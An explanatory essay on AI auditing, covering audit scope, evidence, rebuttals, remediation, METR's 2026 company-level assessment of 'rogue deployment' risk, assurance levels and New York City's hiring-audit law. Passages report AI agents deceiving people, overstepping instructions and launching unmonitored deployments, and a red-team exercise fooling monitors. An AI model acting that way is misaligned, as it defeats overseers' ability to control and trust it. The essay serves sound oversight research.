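# The work of an AI audit beyond running the evaluations

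## What an AI audit includes besides testing

An AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, that tells other people whether claims about the system are true or whether it meets a standard. It draws on two older practices. Financial auditors examine a company's books for investors who cannot see them. Social scientists run audit studies to detect discrimination. In these studies, two testers who are alike except in, say, ethnicity approach the same landlord, and after many such pairs the researchers compare how landlords treated each group. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues proposed similar audits of algorithms, with methods that ranged from reading the code to sending in simulated users (Kun, *Can AI be Accountable?*, 2025). Since then, journalists, academics and consultants have audited hiring software, criminal risk scores, face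 analysis and online platforms. The newest audits examine frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time.

Testing is one part of an AI audit. An evaluation is a test or measurement of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as how often a chatbot gives a wrong answer. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power that a developer (the company that builds the system) reports having used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats both as parts of an audit, whose overall purpose it describes as assurance, meaning giving outsiders good grounds to believe what a company states. The glossary of the Mozilla Foundation's audit-tooling project instead defines an audit as an evaluation that comes with an expectation of accountability. Kun divides accountability into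 three powers held by the people a system affects or someone acting for them: to demand information about what the system did, to discuss it with whoever is responsible, and to impose a sanction. A test score provides some of that information, but it doesn't provide the discussion or the sanction.

Auditors also sort audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company's own staff examine its systems. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as a bank might before buying a chatbot. In a third-party audit, the examiners neither work for the developer nor buy its product. Some writers also count any contractor the company pays as a second party. Brundage and colleagues write that company staff can see a great deal but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders are easier to believe but often lack the access they need to judge the risk. The label "third-party"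 doesn't specify who pays the auditor or who decides what the auditor may see.

### Six tasks around one test

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and a pharmacy chain puts it on its website. An outside auditor writes 1,000 questions about doses, has pharmacists work out the right answers, and finds that the chatbot gets 40 wrong. Even if the test is sound and the pharmacists marked it carefully, whether the result is useful still depends on six other tasks: scoping the audit, discovering harms the test missed, keeping evidence, answering the developer's rebuttals, communicating the results, and tracking remediation (what the developer does to correct the problem).

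An audit's scope is what it covers and leaves out. The auditor here tested the bare model through the developer's programming interface, but the pharmacies' customers use a version with a search tool and a page of the chain's instructions. The 4% error rate is therefore correct for the bare model but does not describe the product customers use. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system after examining only a part or a simplified version of it. Separately, the auditor chooses how broad a question to ask. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, describes a spectrum of inquiries that runs from exploratory through structured and focused to specific (CDT, 2025). An exploratory inquiry starts from known risks but is not limited to them, so it can find problems that nobody foresaw. A dose test is at the specific end of the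 spectrum. It produces a number that the auditor can compare across versions of the chatbot, but it cannot reveal other kinds of problems.

Suppose travellers type in a brand name from home that belongs to a different drug in the country where they are shopping. The chatbot gives an accurate dose for the wrong medicine. None of the 1,000 questions would show this, because the auditor wrote them with local brands in mind. Counter staff who deal with the confused customers may have known for months. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) argues that technical experts can test only the hypotheses that occur to them, and that users see effects that auditors do not. Lam and colleagues therefore built a system in which people without technical training propose hypotheses, find the evidence and write up the results. The obstacle is that examining a whole system requires a user to label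 thousands of outputs, which few people will do unaided.

Two weeks after the test, the developer updates the model and reports that it cannot reproduce the errors. If the auditor kept only the score, nobody can tell who is right. An adequate audit record would include the transcripts, the model version, the settings, and the pharmacists' reasons for marking each answer wrong, so that a second auditor could check the 40 cases independently. Of the six tasks, this is the one where mistakes are hardest to correct, because an auditor can rewrite a confusing report but cannot recover transcripts that were never saved. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state its assumptions and to expire when one of them stops being true, which could be soon for a chatbot that changes every few weeks.

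The developer then submits a rebuttal, its reasoned objection to the finding. It disputes 15 of the 40 errors on the ground that the chatbot was following a newer dosing guideline. The pharmacists look again, agree about six of them, and stand by the other nine, so 34 errors remain. If the auditor had refused to look, the developer could have publicised six real mistakes and cast doubt on the rest of the audit, but accepting the whole objection would have removed nine dangerous answers from the count. Brundage and colleagues ask for structured opportunities for companies to correct factual errors, and for protection against undue influence on the conclusions. This is probably hard to do, because a developer who objects to a finding often also controls whether the auditor gets access next time.

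Someone also has to interpret the results. The manager of the pharmacy chain may take "The chatbot answered 96.6% of questions correctly" as a pass, even though 30 of the 34 errors were among the 200 questions about children. The error rate is 15% for those questions and 0.5% for the rest. The overall figure is accurate, but the manager needs the breakdown to see that the chatbot should be switched off for questions about children. Brundage and colleagues suggest a standard structure for audit reports (scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations), with the full text going to boards and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public.

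Finally, the developer announces a fix. The auditor repeats the 200 questions about children, and the chatbot now gets only two wrong. The auditor then writes 200 new questions of the same kind, and the chatbot gets 24 wrong. The developer has fixed the answers to the published questions but left the underlying fault almost untouched. This may have been unintentional, if its engineers simply trained the model on the examples in the report. An auditor who relied on the announcement or retested only the old questions would have wrongly told the pharmacies that the danger was over.

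### What audit tools cover

The best evidence on how much support auditors have for these tasks comes from *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024). The study draws on interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including large technology companies, startups, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and nonprofits, about which tools they used or built and where they got stuck. It also surveys the tools themselves, counting any software, framework or other resource for audit work. Searches between August 2022 and September 2023 found 390 tools. The final version of the study, which appeared at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2025, includes 435.

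The researchers sorted the tools by purpose and arrived at seven stages of an audit. The table's counts for each stage come from the 390-tool version.

| Stage | What the tools are for | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Choosing which systems and which harms to investigate | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Settling the principles and norms to audit against | 184 |
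| Transparency infrastructure | Giving auditors controlled access to a developer's models and data | 12 |
| Data collection | Gathering evidence outside the developer's own channels | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measuring and explaining how a system behaves | 116 |
| Audit communication | Presenting results to a broader audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organising a response to what the audit found | 13 |

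These numbers are approximate. They add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve two stages, and a summary table in the same version gives slightly higher figures for most stages (194 for standards, 126 for performance analysis). The imbalance is far larger than these discrepancies. Even if all 45 tools added in the final version were for audit communication, which is very unlikely, standards tools would still outnumber communication tools by nearly four to one.

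Of the 184 standards tools, 75 are statements of principle and similar documents, and 41 are checklists or other procedures for self-assessment. Only 8% include any code or data. Even with 184 standards, an auditor may still not know what to measure, and several interviewees complained of this. One civil-society auditor asked, "What are we auditing for?" as audit requirements were entering legislation.

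The small number of tools may prove little, since perhaps nobody needs more than a word processor to write a report. Both communication tools on the list were for visualising datasets, and the interviewees blamed many of their difficulties on things other than tools, above all a lack of money. But the interviewees described a gap in the work as well as in the software. Ojewale and colleagues found that tools for the later stages of an audit were mostly an aspiration, and they came across no registry where auditors could deposit reports for others to find. One interviewee thought that people who design audits should give equal attention to designing the penalties that go with them. Another had seen the audited organisation block publication of the results, and a third had seen one narrow an audit's scope unduly. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising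 with data that users had donated.

Ojewale and colleagues advise auditors to publish concrete demands along with their findings, such as a recall, a product update or a change to marketing claims, because earlier research suggests that explicit demands strongly affect how companies respond. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), by the same five researchers, says that an audit's assessment and report must lead to consequences if they are to serve accountability, and treats this as part of the auditor's work.

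Two of the six tasks, rebuttal and remediation, do not appear among the seven stages. Kun compared the stages with a model of accountability in which someone requests an explanation, the responsible party responds, and the two sides debate, followed by a judgment, a sanction and a change to the AI. Most of these steps had a counterpart among the stages, but debate with the developer (rebuttal) and updates to the AI (remediation) had no explicit one. Keeping evidence also has no stage of its own, though some documentation tools would help with it. These gaps may exist because Ojewale and colleagues built the stages by grouping existing tools, so a task without tools could not become a stage.

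The study's researchers acknowledge that they recruited interviewees largely through their professional networks in North America and Europe and searched mostly in English, so the tools are overwhelmingly Western. They also note that the survey could not count software that companies never mention in public. The bigger problem for frontier models is that the collection ended in September 2023, before most outside assessment of those models began. The typical audit behind it concerned a hiring tool, a public-benefits system or a social media platform. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop abstract, repeats the finding that tools neglect harms discovery, communication and advocacy, but it uses the same 35 interviews, so it adds no independent support.

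An earlier survey does add some. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), first presented at a conference in 2022, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 audit practitioners. Over 65% of them called accountability an unmet need in their work. The survey defined the term narrowly, as a commitment by the audited organisation to address the problems within a set time, which makes the answer a direct complaint about remediation. Some 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, an open-source package for measuring bias, yet only 7% followed a standardised framework for the audit as a whole. Most auditors, then, had instruments, and very few had an agreed procedure. Most also kept their findings private, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and this helps to explain the missing procedure, since auditors cannot easily settle on common methods when they do not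 see each other's work. (Raji is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent in outlook, though the data are separate.)

### Outside assessment of frontier models at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety ...", together with evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep and secure access to non-public information. They define frontier developers as those building general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. An audit of this kind covers much that testing a model cannot show, such as how a company protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally before release, and who can stop a launch. Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels, which express how much confidence an audit's conclusion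 deserves.

They write that frontier AI auditing, by this definition, did not yet exist in December 2025. The closest examples they found were a few early cases. In one, the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed a risk report in which the developer Anthropic argued that its models posed little danger of sabotage. They count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels.

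The paper's seven-part description of practice at that date is unflattering. Most outside evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read the replies, like any paying user. A few government institutes had seen more, including models' written reasoning and internal documents. The work was mostly technical, often covered the model alone, and seldom extended to safeguards or a company's safety culture. Rigour varied widely. Some benchmark questions had leaked into training data, the results of adversarial testing depended on the testers' skill, and neither companies nor evaluators usually published a substantive account of the threats they had in mind. Standardisation had barely begun, and evaluators worked under confidential contracts that each company negotiated separately.

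The remaining three parts, which are public reporting, continuous monitoring, and scale and independence, bear most directly on what happens after a test. Public reporting was sparse, and developers' release documents sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, so readers didn't know whom to ask. There was no continuous monitoring. Evaluators assessed systems at a single point in time, and companies often changed their systems without giving evaluators access to the new version. Only a few developers took part, all voluntarily, and evaluators relied on those companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

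Several people who wrote the report work at organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have an interest in a larger role for auditors. That is a reason for some caution about their proposals, but less of a reason to doubt their description, much of which criticises their own field. The report also notes that government testers in the UK and the US had found safety problems before release, which the developers then addressed. Yet neither remediation nor the handling of rebuttals is one of the seven parts, which suggests that even close observers had little systematic information about either.

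Parts of this picture became outdated in 2026, especially on access. In October, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements covering four outside organisations in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". These evaluators, known as embedded assessors, can look at a company's internal practices as well as its models and are better placed to notice changes, so "snapshot" no longer fits the best cases. It may still fit most of the others, since Anthropic gives its remaining evaluators less access. Participation has also widened, with six companies agreeing to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, though the commitments are voluntary. Standardisation has probably changed least, because each company still agrees terms separately with its embedded assessors.

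## Setting the scope: METR's assessment of four AI companies in early 2026

In early 2026, four competing AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave the outside evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models. METR studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) is over 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on its agreements with the companies. METR also published an account of the terms and of what it conceded in them. Evaluators rarely do this, so the pilot is a good example of how an auditor and a developer settle what an audit covers.

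### One company at a time, one risk, one month

METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model, and looked mainly at how the company used AI agents in its own work. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which METR published in January 2025, had argued that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage risk. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) then set out a plan to assess each developer "as an entity" and combine the results into an industry-wide report.

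Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, puts thousands of copies to work on its own code in February, and releases the model in June. An evaluator who tests it in May can still warn customers, but by then the agents have spent three months inside the company's systems, probably with wider permissions than any customer would give them. The company may also have stronger models that it never releases. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for examining a company's most visible system, finding it well controlled, and missing a riskier one elsewhere. A company-level assessment can also take place at regular intervals rather than at each model launch. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic assessment of a company as "much more promising" for risks from misalignment (models pursuing ends that nobody intended) than an assessment of one model at its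 release.

METR also limited the scope to one kind of risk. It asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. For means, it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks, and what the companies told it about the work their agents did. For motive, it collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or overstepped their instructions, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. For opportunity, it looked at how likely the companies' monitoring was to catch an attempt. The assessment did not cover the effects of chatbots on their users or misuse by customers, so a company could do well in it even if its chatbot helped fraudsters.

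The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. A fixed window makes clear that the conclusion applies to the agents that existed in those four weeks, but it also means the conclusion goes out of date quickly. METR published in May, about two months after the window closed, and expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. It planned from the start to repeat the assessment, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second one for August to October 2026.

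The scope also included each participant's most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers, and ordinary users often see only a summary. The raw version matters for this risk because an agent that intends to cheat may write down its plan. METR also received non-public information about the models' capabilities, how each company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

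### How private findings became a public report

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy, not for approval, but it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments.

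The companies therefore controlled which of their facts were released, while METR controlled the conclusions. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit evaluation reports to a company for review and approval. The pilot agreements gave no company the right to approve the industry-wide report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, and it is, because a company can no longer delete a conclusion it dislikes. However, if a company withholds the fact that best supports a conclusion, METR can still publish the conclusion, but readers have to take more of it on trust.

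### What the terms cost

A company could leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Since approval came after the private reports, a company could apparently read METR's private assessment before deciding whether to stay. Readers of a public report on four companies therefore cannot tell from it whether a fifth began the process and left. If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, the industry will look safer than it is. Even if no company leaves, the possibility gives an evaluator a reason to avoid provoking participants.

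METR also gave companies generous terms on redaction (the removal of information from a published report at a developer's request). Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it describes as "a subjective judgment call". METR states at the start of the report that nothing important to the conclusions is missing apart from the redactions it notes. It adds that companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. Losing those details made the report less persuasive but not less accurate. It would be more worrying if companies removed a detail that METR thought unimportant but another expert would consider important, and nobody outside the process can check whether this happened.

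In some cases METR also left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. This is partly good practice, since any careful auditor drops claims that the evidence doesn't support. But METR describes no matching rule for flattering claims that were equally weak. If those stayed in, the report tilts slightly in the companies' favor, even though every sentence in it is true.

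METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This is odd, given that it chose to assess the companies one by one. METR wrote four private reports, but its headline conclusion is about internal agents in general, so a company with weak monitoring gets much the same headline as one with strong monitoring. A bank choosing a supplier or an insurer pricing a policy would want the comparison that METR avoided.

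METR says openly that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as how often to contest a redaction. METR depends on the companies for access rather than funding. It is funded mainly by donations, refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, and takes no money from the companies, though it uses free model access that they provide. If a donor withdraws, METR can look for another, but only Google can provide access to Google's internal models. A rule about who pays the auditor would not reduce this dependence.

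METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this, and considers the pilot an excellent step towards a form of assessment that others can repeat. It also says that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. Its defence of the report's claims is fairly convincing, since METR controlled the wording and no company could veto the conclusions, but its defence of the omissions is weaker, because readers have only METR's word that they don't matter.

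Whether the bargain was worth it depends on what stricter terms would have produced. They might have led to the same report with fewer gaps, a report on only one company, or no report. Nobody knows which, but four companies stayed to the end of a process that had no established template. The main argument against the bargain is that pilots set precedents. Brundage and colleagues write that early norms about access and disclosure can shape what overseers can realistically demand once oversight becomes more formal. If silent exit becomes normal while audits are voluntary, companies will probably resist giving it up.

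### Four risk categories, three components, four levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a much wider scope for frontier audits than METR's. They want the audits to cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud
- unintended system behaviour, from an agent that deletes critical files to a loss of human control
- information security, including theft of a model or of users' data
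- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or AI-related psychosis

They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. The list covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. It deliberately leaves out slow structural changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Rogue deployments fall under the list's category of unintended behaviour, so METR's pilot examined part of one category.

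For each category, an auditor would examine the company's digital systems, computing hardware, and governance. The digital systems include the models, the filters and tools around them, and the security software. An auditor who doesn't know how much computing power a company has, or what the company uses it for, may miss an entire training run. Governance covers who makes decisions, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners. Understanding governance also helps the auditor judge how far to trust the documents, since an internal safety memo is less credible if its author's bonus depended on an early launch.

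Brundage and colleagues add four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because an audit can cover a great deal and still deserve little confidence. At each higher level, the auditor checks more directly and takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor checks | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually one system, over weeks or a few months: private tests on several versions, the model's written reasoning, some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states, including that its documents match its practice and that no relevant system is missing | $300,000 to $600,000 |
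| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice, over months: repeats of some company tests, tests with safeguards removed, decision records, interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, over several years, with full access to the models, continuous monitoring and accounts of computing use | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
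| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks designed to expose deception, with tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Very little: mainly that nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, given enough investment, and that AAL-4 was not yet feasible. AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppy work, but an audit needs to reach at least AAL-3 to detect most deliberate concealment.

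METR's pilot fits AAL-1 best, although parts of it go further. It is broader than AAL-1, which normally concerns one system and supports few claims about the rest of the company, but it is mostly no deeper. AAL-1 already includes access to a model's written reasoning, and much of what METR knew about internal use and monitoring came from the companies. The evidence METR lists includes statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. These statements matter because a monitor that reads the reasoning could miss a dangerous plan if a company had trained the model to write reassuring reasoning. To check such a statement, an auditor would need something like the training logs, and Brundage and colleagues put samples of those at AAL-2.

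The best argument for a higher placement is an exercise at Anthropic, in which a METR researcher spent three weeks playing a misbehaving agent and trying to disable or fool the company's monitors. This is the kind of direct evidence AAL-2 requires. However, a member of Anthropic's staff had initiated the exercise separately from the pilot, and METR had no equivalent for the other three companies at the time. METR's *Updates* page lists a similar exercise at OpenAI, but only in October 2026. That autumn METR also reviewed two sections of a newer Anthropic risk report. AAL-2 also requires the auditor to repeat some of the company's own tests and to confirm that the model examined is the one in use. The summary of evidence in METR's progress report includes neither check. AAL-1, with some AAL-2 evidence for one company, therefore seems about right.

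This placement affects one half of METR's conclusion more than the other. The claim that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment requires little trust in the companies, because a company has hardly any reason to invent evidence against itself. The claim that agents could not make such a deployment highly robust requires much more trust, because an undisclosed stronger model or an incident that a company kept quiet could overturn it. The first claim is therefore probably better supported than the second.

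### When a company refuses access

An auditor also needs a rule for what to report when the company withholds evidence. Financial auditors, who have detailed rules for this, first distinguish between finding that the accounts are wrong and being unable to get enough evidence to tell.

If a retailer's managers won't let the auditor watch a stock count, the international standard *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* bases the auditor's opinion on how much of the accounts an undetected error could affect. If the count covers one small warehouse, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of an error there. If it covers nearly all the stock, the auditor would normally give a disclaimer of opinion, which states that the auditor has not been able to form an opinion. The managers'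 refusal alone doesn't justify an adverse opinion, which states that the accounts as a whole are wrong and requires sufficient evidence of serious and widespread misstatement.

Under ISA 705, the auditor must ask management to lift the restriction before reaching any of these outcomes. If management refuses, the auditor informs the people who oversee it, usually the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are widespread, the auditor withdraws from the audit where the law and circumstances allow, and otherwise gives a disclaimer. An auditor who withdraws may also have a duty to tell regulators or the company's owners.

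The US rules are somewhat stricter about refusals by the client. *AS 3105* (2017), a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, states that the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client significantly restricts the audit. A qualified opinion must use the word "except" or "exception", because "subject to" is not forceful enough. The exception must also refer to the possible errors in the accounts and not just to the restriction, so that readers learn what might be wrong as well as what the auditor didn't see.

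METR's silent exit works almost in reverse. In a financial audit, a refusal goes to the board and then usually into the auditor's report. In the pilot, a company could respond to an unwelcome request by leaving, and the public would never learn that METR had made the request. The difference comes mostly from bargaining power. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, so cancelling the audit doesn't get it out of trouble, whereas METR's four participants had volunteered. (A law that fixes the scope of an audit, as New York City's does for hiring software, changes that balance.)

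Brundage and colleagues want frontier auditors to go further and draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. In law, this means assuming that the missing evidence would have counted against the party that withheld it. They cite both accounting standards as established practice, but those standards only require the auditor to limit or withhold the opinion, and neither treats a refusal as proof of a fault. The closest statement in ISA 705 is that restrictions by management may affect the auditor's assessment of the risk of fraud.

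A developer may refuse a request because the material contains customers' data, or because a leak would help someone steal a model. An auditor who treated every refusal as an admission of a problem would penalise developers for careful security. But if refusals have no consequences, a developer can hide its worst problem by declining one request. The condition "without adequate justification" partly addresses this, and Brundage and colleagues also want a fair arbitration process for disagreements. A workable rule might let the auditor make the unfavourable assumption when estimating risk, as long as the report labels it as an assumption and not a finding.

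### A scope statement with one refusal

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to describe the risks the audit covered, what it left out, and why, including any denial of access. Suppose an auditor examines the same risk METR did, at a developer whose agents do 70% of their work on a research cluster (a large group of linked computers) and 30% on a product cluster. The developer shares the research cluster's monitoring logs but withholds the product cluster's, saying they contain customers' data.

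A qualified opinion may look sufficient, since the auditor has seen the larger share. For warehouse stock it might be, because an error in one warehouse leaves the count in the others intact. But a rogue deployment needs only one unwatched place to run. The possible effect of the missing logs therefore extends to the whole conclusion about the company, and the right outcome is a disclaimer. The scope statement could read:

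> We express no conclusion on whether the company would have detected a rogue deployment between 1 and 31 March, because it refused us the monitoring logs for its product cluster, where by its figures its agents did 30% of their work. The company told us that the logs contained customers' data. We offered to read them at its offices after its staff had removed that data, but it refused again without giving a further reason, and we informed the board. We then interviewed two engineers and read the monitoring software's settings, but could not determine from either whether monitoring was running on the product cluster in March. On the research cluster, we hid 40 simulated rogue agents, and the company's monitors caught 37 within a day. This result does not apply to the product cluster. We tested the three models that the company identified as its most capable and read their unedited reasoning,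 but relied on the company's word that it had no stronger model. We did not examine misuse by customers, theft of models by outsiders or harm to users' mental health, because our budget did not cover them. Our work on the research cluster provides limited assurance (AAL-1). In our estimate of the company's overall risk, we assume, but have not established, that no monitoring was running on the product cluster.

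An accountant would object to the third paragraph. The PCAOB tells auditors who disclaim an opinion not to list the procedures they performed or give favourable opinions on individual items, because both tend to overshadow the disclaimer. Here too, the developer could advertise "37 of 40" and omit the rest. But the result is useful to the developer's engineers and the next auditor, so it seems better to keep it and put the disclaimer first.

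The assumption in the last paragraph is the adverse inference. It would have been unfair after the first refusal, when the developer had a plausible reason. The auditor's offer addressed that reason, and the developer refused again without giving another. If the developer later produces the logs, the auditor can replace the assumption with evidence from them.

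## Scope set by rules: New York City's hiring law and the White House Accord

METR had to negotiate with four companies over what it could examine and publish. A rule can settle those questions in advance for every company at once. New York City tried this in 2021 with Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring software. The law fixed what an auditor must measure, down to the formula, but left employers to decide whether they needed an audit. The White House took a much looser approach in September 2026, in an agreement with six AI companies. That agreement has nearly the opposite weakness, because it names the companies that need an auditor but doesn't specify what the auditor must measure.

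### Which hiring tools need an audit

Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people, if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the rules for applying the law and began enforcing them in July 2023. Under those rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human judgment.

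This makes coverage depend on facts that only the employer knows. An employer that weights a software score at 36%, an interview at 34% and a written test at 30% needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, it no longer needs one, even though the same software is rejecting almost the same people. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and those who think they are exempt don't have to tell anyone.

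A covered employer may not use the tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped build, sell or use the tool, and during the audit can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or the vendor picks and pays the auditor, and in practice the audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest. Several employers can share one audit of the same product under certain conditions.

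The employer must then post a summary on its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the results for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. The law doesn't require the employer to act on a bad result. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation.

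### The impact ratio

The required measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 40 of 200 women and 90 of 300 men, the rates are 20% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, but US employment regulators have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination since 1978. The tool in this example would have had to advance eight more women to reach 0.8.

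The ratio is easy to calculate and compare, but it doesn't show whether the tool picked the right people. A program that chose applicants at random would be useless, yet it would score close to 1.00. The ratio also doesn't show whether a gap comes from the software or from differences between the applicants, and it can't include people who saw the advertisement and didn't apply. The required groups don't cover age or disability.

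Sample size matters too. A tool that advances 4 of 20 women and 9 of 30 men also has a ratio of 0.67, but chance would produce a gap that large more than 40% of the time. With the larger numbers above, chance would produce one about 1% of the time. A reader who sees only the ratio can't tell the two results apart, which is a good reason for the law to require the counts as well.

Shared audits can also hide a single employer's results by pooling them with others. For example, the 200 women and 300 men might have applied to two companies. The first advanced 10 of 100 women and 60 of 200 men, a ratio of 0.33. The second advanced 30 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, a ratio of 1.00. Both companies could publish the pooled ratio of 0.67, which is twice the first company's own ratio and a third lower than the second's.

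For tools that give scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If half of the women and half of the men do, the ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 25 highest scorers, all 25 could still be men, and an auditor who followed the formula correctly would miss it.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

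The main study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), in which 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice for candidates, both under 5%. Wright and colleagues don't conclude that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may use no hiring software, may use it in a way that falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the rules, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this condition "null compliance".

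Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools treat groups about equally by this measure. But an employer that gets a bad draft result can stop using the tool, which would be a success for the law, or decide that the law never covered it, which would be an evasion. Either way, the bad result stays out of public view, so the posted audits are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

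*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people involved in audits under New York City's hiring law. Interviewees said the law defined the tools it covers so narrowly that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed among themselves about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

Enforcement didn't make up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law. The city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, three quarters of those about hiring tools didn't reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance.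 The state's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases.

The Comptroller's office could make that comparison only because it knew which companies the department had examined. The 17 cases are potential violations, so the two teams may have disagreed in part about what the law requires. But the difference between one and 17 is too large for borderline cases alone to explain.

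It would help to require every large employer to post either an audit or a signed statement of why it doesn't need one. Posting neither would then be a violation, and a regulator could test the stated reasons. The same rule would suit frontier developers, who could otherwise decide privately that a model used only inside the company falls outside an audit requirement.

### What the White House Accord fixes

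President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The document is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding.

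Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits that each company commits to under the Accord. First, internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" separately assesses whether they work. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all three and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

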